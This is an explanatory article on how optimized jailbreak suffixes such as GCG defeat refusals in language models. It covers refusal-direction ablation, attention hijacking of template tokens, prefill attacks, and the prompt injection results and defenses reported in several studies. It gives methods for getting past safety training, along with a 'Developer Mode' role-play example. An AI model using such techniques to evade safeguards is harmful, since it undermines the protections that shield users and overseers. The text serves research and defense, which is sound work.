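# How adversarial suffixes and optimized jailbreak strings act inside language models

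## Optimized suffixes and the tools for studying them

An adversarial suffix is a short string of text that, when added to the end of a harmful request, makes a safety-trained language model answer instead of refusing. To a human reader, the string is mostly gibberish made up of word fragments, code and punctuation. A program finds the string by repeated trial against a particular model, whereas in the more familiar kind of jailbreak (any input that gets a model past its safety training), a person invents a role-play or a cover story.

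Modern research on optimized suffixes began in July 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, introduced a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Earlier automatic searches had struggled against safety-trained chat models, but GCG succeeded on several of them. Most of the strings that researchers have since analyzed come from GCG or one of its descendants. These strings look like gibberish, so their effect is much harder to explain than why a cover story might work on a model that learned from human writing. Explaining it requires examining the model's internals.

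### The parts of the model

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models discussed here. It then uses the last layer's vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

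Every token position keeps its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two steps as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

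where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$. The first addition comes from attention and the second from an MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network in its own right). The subscripts matter. The MLP layer works on position $i$ alone, while attention takes in positions 1 to $i$, so attention is the only route by which information gets from one token to another. Each layer runs several attention heads side by side. A head gives every available position a weight between 0 and 1 and adds up transformed copies of the vectors there in those proportions. "Available" means the token itself and the tokens before it, never the later ones. This restriction is causal masking.

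A chat model receives a whole conversation as one unbroken run of tokens. The software around it inserts fixed markers, the chat template, to show where each speaker starts and stops. As Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, point out, nothing in the architecture keeps the speakers apart except these markers. A schematic attack then has four segments:

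| Segment, in order | Content | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A question about how to pick a lock | The user |
| Suffix | A line of optimized gibberish | The search program |
| Template tokens | Markers that close the user's message and open the model's turn | The chat software |
| Reply | A refusal, or an agreeing sentence followed by instructions | The model |

Templates put markers before the request as well, but "template tokens" here will always mean the ones between the user's message and the reply.

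Because of causal masking, the suffix cannot change the vectors at the request's positions, which come before it. It can have an effect only at its own positions, at the template tokens or in the reply. The template tokens are the first positions whose wording is constant and where attention can draw on both the request and the complete suffix. This makes them a convenient place to compare prompts, and much of the research takes its measurements there.

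### What the search asks for

GCG starts from a placeholder string and improves it one token at a time. At each step, it uses a gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement token would help at each position. This estimate is rough because tokens are discrete, so GCG runs the model on a sample of the promising swaps and keeps the one that does best. It then repeats the process from the new string.

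A swap "helps" if it makes the model more likely to open its response with a sentence that agrees to the request and restates it. Zou and colleagues chose an opening over a complete harmful answer because any request has many possible answers, and because a complete answer would tie the string to one request. The opening must restate the request because, if the score rewarded only an agreeable first word, a string could score well by getting the model to ignore the question and tell a joke. The method assumes that a model that begins by agreeing will usually go on to answer the request.

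The search scores a suffix only by the model's output. The gradient passes through every layer, but no layer has its own target, and the score does not directly reward a weaker refusal signal, a shift in attention, or any other internal change. Internal changes during a successful attack are therefore by-products of the search, and researchers have to find them afterwards. Two suffixes with the same score could in principle work in different ways.

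GCG may not need the gradient. Hofer and colleagues adapted it to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. They compared the standard search, which uses the gradient to propose swaps, with a version that proposed them at random. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the standard one about 25%. If the result carries over to jailbreaks, the strings' properties come mainly from the test that selects among the proposed swaps, rather than from the gradient.

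### Tools for looking inside

The simplest tool is subtraction. A researcher runs the model on a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, and takes the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t)$$

The result is a difference-in-means direction. Arditi and colleagues computed theirs from 128 requests of each kind. On its own, such a direction shows only a correlation with harm, because harmful and harmless requests also differ in topic and vocabulary, and the average difference may include those differences too.

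Intervening on the model gives stronger evidence. Adding $r$ to the residual stream during a harmless request tests whether the direction is sufficient to produce a behavior. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma 7B, a small Google model, it refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction tests whether it is necessary for the behavior. The removal replaces each vector $x$ with $x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Much of the later work on suffixes depends on the refusal direction.

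A linear probe also uses a direction, but one learned from labeled examples. It is a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector and compares the total with a threshold. For example, a researcher might train a probe on the vector at the last template token to predict whether the request was harmful. If the probe predicts well on new requests, the vector contains that information in an easily readable form, although the model may not use it.

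Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *MechAudit-40* that a detector can recognize attacks accurately without explaining how they work. They built a detector, more elaborate than a linear probe, that inspects a model's internal vectors for signs of attack. They tested it on 40 kinds of attack, including GCG, across five open models. It caught 81.1% of held-out attack runs and raised false alarms on 0.70% of ordinary runs. An alarm indicates that the model has encountered something like an attack, but not whether the attack worked.

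Attention knockout and activation patching test causes directly, and both suit the four-segment prompt well. In a knockout, the researcher sets the attention weights between two groups of positions to zero and runs the model otherwise as normal. If a suffix gets the model to answer the lock-picking question, the researcher can block the template tokens from attending to the suffix and see whether the refusal returns. If it does, the attack depended on that path. This doesn't show that the path is enough by itself, and the knockout may simply have broken the model, so a careful experiment includes controls for damage.

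Patching, by contrast, copies chosen activations from a run where the suffix works into a run on the same request where a different suffix fails. If the second run then produces the answer, those activations were sufficient to change the outcome, at least with the rest of that prompt in place. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used both methods to trace the path from the suffix to the reply.

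Looking at attention weights alone gives weaker evidence than either method. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) used GCG to optimize strings placed before the request instead of after it. In successful attacks on Llama-2-7B, most layers gave more attention to the request than to the adversarial string, whereas with suffixes the later layers gave more attention to the string. Attention patterns therefore depend on the layout of the prompt and cannot by themselves identify what caused the answer.

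### Deciding whether an attack worked

All of these experiments require judging whether each reply counts as a successful attack. The attack success rate is the fraction of attempts that do. The early convention was to search the reply for stock refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if none appeared. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists 29 such phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI", "illegal" and even "Hello!".

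The method takes little compute, but it counts nonsense and answers to other questions as successes, and it counts a full set of harmful instructions as a failure if the reply also remarks that the whole thing is illegal. Grading the answer is a stronger test because it checks whether the reply supplies what the request sought. StrongREJECT, a common rubric, gives a refusal zero and scores any other reply on how specific and convincing it is. Ben-Tov and colleagues use a classifier from the same project that grades replies from 0 to 1. They count scores of 0.65 and above as success, 0.35 and below as failure, and anything in between as borderline.

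The choice can change a result beyond recognition. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran GCG on 50 harmful requests and scored the replies in three ways:

| Model | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34% | 4% | 18% |
| Vicuna 7B | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 24% | 28% |

Without human labels, we can't tell which of the two right-hand columns is more accurate, but both are far lower than the left one. The fault is clear with an attack that translates requests into rarely used languages, which scored 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% by the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies selected for Vicuna and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

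*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automatic judges with a single human annotator on the same 1,040 replies to GCG attacks from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The annotator marked 48 replies as real successes. Phrase matching missed 7 of these and added 27 false ones, so about four in ten of the successes it reported were wrong. Other judges did worse, including OpenAI's moderation tool, which missed 35 and added 45, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The choice of judge also changed which model looked weaker. Llama-3 looked much weaker under the moderation tool and Llama-2 looked weaker under a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, while the human labels showed hardly any difference. A language model given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no verdict came closest to the annotator's labels.

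The choice of judge matters even more when the judge also guides the attack. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports success rates from 6% to 88% for one GCG variant against Qwen2-7B, depending on which language model served as judge both during and after the search.

An attack's measured success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. They also gave Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times with no attack, and half of the requests got at least one response that counted as a success under the rubric. A suffix's success rate therefore means little without the rate for the same requests, without the suffix, over the same number of attempts.

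### How well suffixes work on newer models

GCG became famous for its 2023 results. Zou and colleagues reported success on nearly every request for Vicuna-7B and, using a single suffix for many requests, on 88% for Llama-2-7B. Strings built on open models also worked on the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 available then. These results are now dated, and some were hard to reproduce even at the time. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published GCG success rates for Llama-2-7B, which range from 23.7% to 88%. Wan and colleagues, using human labels, found a rate of 4.2%. The benchmark group MLCommons, which reviewed many kinds of jailbreak for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), also could not always reproduce published rates.

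Attack success rates vary widely among open models. With GPT-4 as judge, Eddoubi and colleagues measured 94% on Mistral 7B, 91% on Vicuna, 45% on Qwen2.5-7B, 40% on Llama-2-7B and 11% on DeepSeek 7B. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports 77% for Mistral and only 5% for Llama-3-8B, and attributes the difference to Meta's safety training. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that rates fell as models grew, from 62.6% on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. However, the study ran a modest search and compared three models, each from a different developer. Size also cannot fully explain the differences, since rates range from 11% to 94% among models with about 7 billion parameters.

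Vicuna's high scores deserve little weight, because the model answered 83% of harmful requests with no attack at all when Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, allowed 15 tries per request. Their comparison is useful for closed models, where an attacker has to use strings optimized on other models. GCG suffixes transferred this way raised the rate on GPT-4o from 7% to 15%. On Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 2% with the suffixes and 5% without them. Hofer and colleagues found similar results with prompt injections. They transferred only cases in which the search had already succeeded against Qwen3-4B, but the strings still succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though one set reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these studies tested GCG strings on the newer models that the developers of these closed models have since released.

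An attacker who has the model's weights is in a much stronger position. *Claudini* (2026) reports that the newest methods derived from GCG succeed up to 80% of the time against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content, and 100% of the time in prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. Outsiders cannot run such a search on GPT-5 or Claude, so the low figures for those models measure how poorly strings optimized on other models transfer to them. How often strings optimized directly against GPT-5 or Claude would succeed remains unknown.

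## How suffixes suppress the refusal direction

A successful suffix turns a refusal into an answer, so it makes sense to look for its effect in the computation that produces refusals. In many open chat models, much of that computation depends on one direction in the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues found they could use this direction to switch refusal off and on, then examined how an adversarial suffix affects it.

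### One direction in 13 models

The refusal direction $r$ is the difference in means defined above. Computing it at every layer and template token produces many candidates for each model. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate whose removal most reduced refusals on a separate set of 32 harmful requests. Adding it also had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's output on harmless requests almost unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction there might only block the word "I", with which many refusals begin. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small model from Alibaba, the chosen direction came from the last template token at layer 15 of 24.

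If $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length one, the number $\hat{r}^{\top}x$, which we'll call the refusal signal, measures how far an activation $x$ extends along it. Removing the direction sets the signal to zero at every layer and position, so no part of the model can use it. Adding $r$ raises the signal at all positions of one layer. Because $r$ is the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations, adding it to the harmless average gives exactly the harmful average.

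Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals and led the models to give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Adding the direction had the weakest effect in Llama-3 70B, where the odds of refusal on the validation requests were only slightly better than even.

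Removing the refusal direction is also about as effective as a suffix in some models. On 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, Qwen 7B with the direction permanently removed gave harmful answers to 79.2%, while GCG suffixes optimized separately for each request reached 79.5%. Removal doesn't work by damaging the model's general abilities, since scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family.

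Removing the refusal direction from Llama-2 7B produced harmful answers to 79.9% of requests, but only to 22.6% when the prompt began with Meta's standard safety instructions, so some of the model's caution evidently survives without the direction. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing one direction suppresses refusal in the smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more, regardless of the method used to find the direction. In these larger models, refusal seems to occupy several dimensions. The claim that a single direction controls refusal is well supported for the 2023 and 2024 models that Arditi and colleagues tested, but it should not be assumed to hold for later ones.

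### One suffix in Qwen 1.8B

Arditi and colleagues studied suffixes in Qwen 1.8B Chat, using one adversarial suffix that worked on many requests. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each three times: as written, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. The random suffix served as a control, because any extra text between the request and the reply might weaken the refusal signal. They also ran 128 harmless requests as a baseline.

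At the last template token, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction,

$$\cos(x, r) = \frac{\hat{r}^{\top}x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was high for harmful requests and stayed high with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix it dropped until it closely resembled the similarity for harmless requests. By this measure, a harmful request with the suffix attached looks like an ordinary question.

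A cosine can fall for two reasons, however. The refusal signal in the numerator may shrink, or the rest of the vector may grow and swamp it. The next step of the study helps to tell these apart, because it measures contributions to the signal itself. The residual stream is a running sum, so the signal at any layer splits exactly into the parts that earlier components wrote:

$$\hat{r}^{\top}x^{(l)} = \hat{r}^{\top}x^{(1)} + \sum_{k<l}\Big(\sum_{h}\hat{r}^{\top}a^{(k,h)} + \hat{r}^{\top}m^{(k)}\Big)$$

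Here $x^{(1)}$ is the token's starting vector, $a^{(k,h)}$ is the output of attention head $h$ in layer $k$, and $m^{(k)}$ is the output of that layer's MLP. This method, direct feature attribution, counts only what a component adds directly to the refusal direction. It leaves out any effect the component has by changing the input to later layers.

Arditi and colleagues picked the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests without a suffix. When they added the adversarial suffix, these heads contributed far less than they did with no suffix or a random one.

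The attention weights suggest why. On a plain harmful request, the eight heads attend from the last template token mainly to the request. When the adversarial suffix is present, they attend to the suffix instead. Each head's weights add up to 1, so more attention to the suffix means less for other tokens, and here much of it came from the request. A random suffix of the same length drew less attention away from the request.

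Plausibly, the suffix attracts the attention of the heads that would normally pick up the harmful content, those heads write less into the refusal direction, and the model answers. Arditi and colleagues observed this sequence but did not force the heads to attend to the request again to see whether the refusal came back. They also studied only one suffix on one model with 1.8 billion parameters, and they say their analysis is not a full explanation.

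### Restoring the signal during an attack

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in three larger models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B) in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They make the much bolder claim that very different jailbreaks all work by suppressing the refusal direction. Besides GCG, they tested PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request until the jailbreak succeeds; AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm; and human-written templates.

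They applied each attack to 400 HarmBench requests and kept the prompts that succeeded. Then they averaged how far each attack had moved the activation at the last token and compared this average shift with the reverse of the refusal direction. In all three models, the shifts for all four attacks aligned much more closely with the reversed direction than with a random one. But unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so even weak alignment would beat a random direction. Even with a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of the shift's squared length would lie along the refusal direction, and the rest would lie in other directions.

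Their intervention is better evidence. They ran the successful attacks again, but replaced the refusal signal with its average for the same harmful requests without any attack:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x + \bar{r}_{\text{harmful}}$$

where $\bar{r}_{\text{harmful}}$ is the average of $\hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$ over the original requests. The attack could still change everything else about the activation, but not the refusal signal. Success rates fell dramatically for every attack on every model, and the quality of the models' text did not suffer. For GCG, this extends the finding from Qwen 1.8B to three more models and to many suffixes.

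### Training models to refuse without the signal

If attacks work by lowering the refusal signal, a model that can refuse without it should be harder to attack. Yu and colleagues trained their three models to do this. They fine-tuned each one on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers, plus 150 harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. During some of the training passes on harmful requests, they removed the refusal direction from the model's activations and still trained the model to refuse. The direction drifts as the weights change, so they recomputed it every four steps. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

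The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three automatic judges. "Direct removal" means the attacker edits the refusal direction out of the model's activations.

| Model | Attack | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Training with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GCG | 27.1% | 28.3% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Direct removal | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | GCG | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% |
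| Mistral-7B | Direct removal | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | GCG | 61.4% | 54.7% | 11.6% |
| Gemma-7B | Direct removal | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The middle column shows results from training on the same requests and refusals without the removal, so the extra protection comes from the removal, not the data. General ability hardly changed, with Llama-3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling from 65.9 to 65.2.

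Yu and colleagues take the drop in GCG's success as further support for a shared mechanism, but their comparison with other defenses makes this less clear. Latent adversarial training disturbs the residual stream in whatever way most favors a harmful answer, without specifically targeting the refusal direction. On Llama-3-8B, it cut GCG's success to 9.1%, lower than their method did, yet directly removing the refusal direction still worked 45.0% of the time. A model can thus become much more resistant to suffixes while still depending heavily on the refusal direction. Perhaps the suffixes were less able to lower the refusal signal in that model, but the success rates alone can't show whether this happened.

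Some of the GCG prompts that still jailbroke the retrained Llama-3 made it answer in Italian or in heavy slang. These suffixes exploited something that training against one direction had not covered. Yu and colleagues point out that the harmless requests used to compute their refusal direction were nothing like this, and suggest computing it from more varied language.

### Smaller repairs

Changing the refusal signal by a fixed amount on every prompt assumes that the same mechanism explains every jailbreak. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) give a reason to doubt this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They applied 35 attack styles to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on activations at the last prompt token to predict which attempts would succeed. On familiar attack styles, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and more than 80% in three of the five models.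 On a style left out of training, they often did worse than guessing, although they did better on one Mistral model. If a weak refusal signal were the main difference between successes and failures in every style, even a simple probe should have learned to detect it and predicted success on new styles. But probes can learn features specific to the attacks in their training data, so the result weakens the case for a shared mechanism without refuting it.

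Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, start from the same doubt and explain one jailbreak at a time. Their method, LOCA, looks for the smallest set of internal changes that turns a successful jailbreak into a refusal. It uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into a large number of directions, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts.

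LOCA first runs the plain request, which the model refuses, and then the jailbreak version, which it answers. It pairs up the tokens of the two prompts, stretching or shortening the plain request to fit. For any token and any concept direction $v$, it can then replace the jailbreak's value along $v$ with the plain request's value:

$$x'_{\text{jail}} = x_{\text{jail}} - vv^{\top}x_{\text{jail}} + vv^{\top}x_{\text{plain}}$$

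The algebra is the same as in Yu and colleagues' restoration, but each change affects one token and one concept, and the replacement value comes from the same request. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so LOCA estimates the benefit of each. Let $D$ be the gap between the model's predictions for the first word of its reply to the two prompts (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). To a first approximation, a change alters $D$ by

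$$\big(\nabla D \cdot v\big)\,\big(v \cdot (x_{\text{plain}} - x_{\text{jail}})\big)$$

The left factor is how sensitive the prediction is to movement along $v$, and the right factor is how far the change would move the activation. LOCA makes the change with the most negative estimate, recalculates, and repeats up to 20 times.

In Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight changes in an early layer were enough on average to bring back the refusal. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine, Qwen3-8B ten and Gemma-2-2B twelve, mostly in later layers. Earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes. In Llama's early layers, most changes fell on tokens in the user's message, while in the middle layers they shifted toward template tokens and punctuation. This is consistent with a model that first processes the message's content and then collects the result near the start of the reply. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*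 (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) also concludes that refusal representations are spread across layers and positions.

Adversarial suffixes are a small part of this study. Kumar and Ahuja took their prompts from Kirch and colleagues, whose 35 attack styles include GCG, and kept those that succeeded on each model. Their averages of six to eight changes pool all the surviving attacks, so they don't measure suffixes alone. The one case they describe in detail is an AutoDAN prompt that tells Llama to act in a "Developer Mode". Two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal. One change, at a template token, strengthened a concept linked to harmful requests. The other, at a punctuation mark, weakened a concept linked to harmless coding requests. Strengthening the first concept alone did not restore the refusal, which suggests that this jailbreak did more than hide the request's harmfulness.

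Such readings call for caution, partly because LOCA counts a refusal as restored when the first word of the reply matches that of the original refusal. A model can begin with "I" and then comply, and in about 10% of the Llama cases the refusal and the jailbroken answer began with the same word. Kumar and Ahuja also graded complete replies for 50 Llama prompts, and LOCA still beat the older methods. A second reason for caution is the surprising result that pairing the tokens of the two prompts at random worked as well as pairing them in order. The exact source of a replacement value seems to matter little, perhaps because most tokens of a refused request carry similar safety information.

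### Cause of compliance or trace of an earlier change

There is good evidence that suffixes lower the refusal signal, that removing the signal produces compliance, and that restoring it stops the attack. But the removal and restoration experiments each leave a gap in the evidence that suffixes work by lowering the signal.

Removing the refusal direction erases it at every position, including those of the request. A suffix can lower the signal only from its own position onward, because causal masking prevents later tokens from affecting the request's activations. Compliance after removal therefore doesn't prove that a suffix's smaller reduction would have the same effect. A fairer test would lower the signal only at the suffix and template tokens, by as much as a real suffix does, and count how many refusals disappear.

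Restoring the refusal signal to its average on harmful prompts shows that the signal can override a suffix, but it is weaker evidence that the suffix had to lower the signal to work. Restoration is nearly the same operation as adding the signal, which makes models refuse even harmless requests, such as discussing the benefits of yoga. It would therefore probably also stop an attack that worked in some other way.

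Work on earlier token positions suggests that something else causes this drop. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied where refusal begins in Qwen2.5-3B using pairs of questions that differ in one word, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. They copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one, at one token position and a few layers at a time, and checked whether the model now refused the harmless question. Copying at the word "bomb" caused refusal from the early layers on. The effect was strongest in the middle layers at the next token, the question mark. It then faded over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. The pattern was similar across 40 pairs.

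The activations that can trigger a refusal are therefore already present at the end of the request, and a later suffix cannot alter them. Hu and colleagues used this to build a detector that reads the middle layers at all positions. Although they filtered jailbreaks out of its training data, it flagged 85% to 97% of GCG prompts on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with the threshold set to give 10% false alarms on harmless requests that sound risky. A linear probe caught 64% to 83%. A simple filter for improbable text caught every GCG prompt, so the detector is not needed as a defense against gibberish, but its results are evidence that signs of a harmful request remain readable during the attack. However, copying activations shows only that they are sufficient for a refusal, and Hu and colleagues did not establish which of them the model needs when it refuses normally.

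These results suggest that the low refusal signal at the template tokens is an intermediate step between the suffix and compliance. It probably causes compliance, because the signal strongly controls refusal in these models, and it results from the template tokens failing to pick up information still present at the request's own positions. Arditi and colleagues' attention measurements suggest where that failure occurs. Ben-Tov and colleagues supply the missing intervention by blocking attention from the suffix to the template tokens, which makes GCG attacks fail. They measured how much the suffix contributes along that path, but did not establish how its contribution relates to the refusal direction.

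## The route from the suffix to the start of the reply

A suffix has two direct paths to the reply. Template tokens can attend to it, and so can the reply tokens as the model writes them. Only the first path can affect the reply's first token, because the model predicts that token from the vector at the last template token. From the second token onward, both paths can affect the reply, because reply tokens can attend to the suffix itself or to template tokens that already carry information from it.

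The architecture settles this much, but not which path real attacks depend on. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested that on Gemma2-2B.

### Blocking the path and copying what it carries

They took 1,000 successful GCG attacks and blocked each path leaving the suffix in turn. Blocking the path into the template tokens made attacks fail, even though the suffix was still in the prompt and the reply tokens could still attend to it directly. This knockout shows that the path is necessary.

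Part of this result was predictable. If the block covers every layer, nothing from the suffix reaches the template tokens, and the model computes the first word of its reply almost as if the suffix were absent, although the suffix still places the template tokens further from the request. A model that refuses the plain request should then start to refuse again. The experiment also shows that the suffix's direct path to the reply is not enough to restore the jailbreak once the reply has begun. It does not show what the template tokens pass on from the suffix, which could be just a push toward an agreeing first word or something that matters for the whole answer.

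Patching tests the same path from the other side. Ben-Tov and colleagues assembled 300 pairs of runs, each pair on a single request, with a suffix that succeeded in one run and a suffix that failed in the other. At the template tokens, they replaced the attention outputs of the failed run with those of the successful one:

$$\mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}_i(\text{failed run}) \;\leftarrow\; \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}_i(\text{successful run}), \qquad i \in \text{template tokens}$$

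The copied vectors contain information from the rest of the prompt that the model collected at the template tokens. Copying them could turn a failed attack into a successful one, which is evidence that this information is enough to make an attack succeed.

This evidence of sufficiency has limits, however. The failing suffix stayed in the prompt and may already have contributed to the result. The copied outputs also include whatever the template tokens gathered from the request and from each other, so the test does not isolate what came from the suffix. Both experiments used a single model with about 2 billion parameters.

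Separate evidence suggests that template tokens are important for safety. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the tokens that open the model's turn, inserted them again partway through a reply, and compared the activations there with those at ordinary reply tokens. Harmful and harmless conversations were far easier to tell apart at the inserted tokens, and became easier still as the reply grew longer. Inserting a newline instead made them much harder to tell apart than inserting the template tokens did. The result is consistent with an attack that has to pass through these tokens, although the model may not use the information that can be read there.

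### Why the first few words matter so much

A simple explanation for all of this is that the suffix may only get the model to start with the agreeing opening that GCG searches for, acting through the template tokens. The model may then continue because people who start by agreeing usually follow through.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, give the best reason to take this seriously. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a condition they call shallow safety alignment. To measure it, they paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5. They fed each answer to a safety-trained model and to the base model it was built from, one token at a time, and measured how far apart the two models' predictions were:

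$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before token $k$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the gap was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model predicts its next words much as the untrained one would.

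A few words of refusal are also enough to make a model without safety training look safe. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its reply with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. The same two openings lowered the rate for Gemma's base model from 85.4% to 8.7% and 1.0%, respectively. Base models have learned from ordinary text that refusals tend to continue as refusals, so safety training can get most of its effect by making the model likely to open with a refusal.

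Standard training gives a model little reason to learn more than this. Human writers who produce example replies don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model itself has produced, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, where it could be penalized. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ factors as

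$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

and training can push the product to zero by lowering the first factor alone. An attacker who supplies $h_1$ then meets no further resistance.

When Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, compared with almost never without a prefill. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%. Recent open models have the same weakness. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried 23 kinds of prefill on 50 models and obtained harmful responses from every model, often on more than 95% of requests. Allowing the attacker 115 tries per request raised these rates, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 83% over the same number of tries with no prefill.

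### Suffixes when the agreement is already there

A GCG suffix does more than force an agreeing opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues started the model's reply with agreement and compared success rates with and without a GCG suffix in the prompt. The suffix raised the success rate even though the agreeing opening was already in place.

They then repeated the knockout with the reply prefilled to begin by agreeing. Blocking the path from the suffix to the template tokens still defeated most of the attacks. This result could not have been predicted from the architecture. The prefilled words come after the template tokens, so they cannot change those tokens' vectors, and the block cannot change the prefilled words. The suffix's contribution through the template tokens must therefore affect the text that follows the agreement. Later reply tokens presumably receive it by attending to the template tokens.

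Agreement also did not guarantee an answer. In some failed attacks, the model began by agreeing and then refused. Similarly, even when Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply with 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model did not continue with harmful content in 43% of cases. An agreeing start makes a harmful answer much more likely, but something in these models can still prevent it.

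Retraining supplies a further test. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. In half of the training passes, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so that the model learned to break off. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve its general behavior. This is how attack success rates changed:

| Attack | Before | After |
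|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

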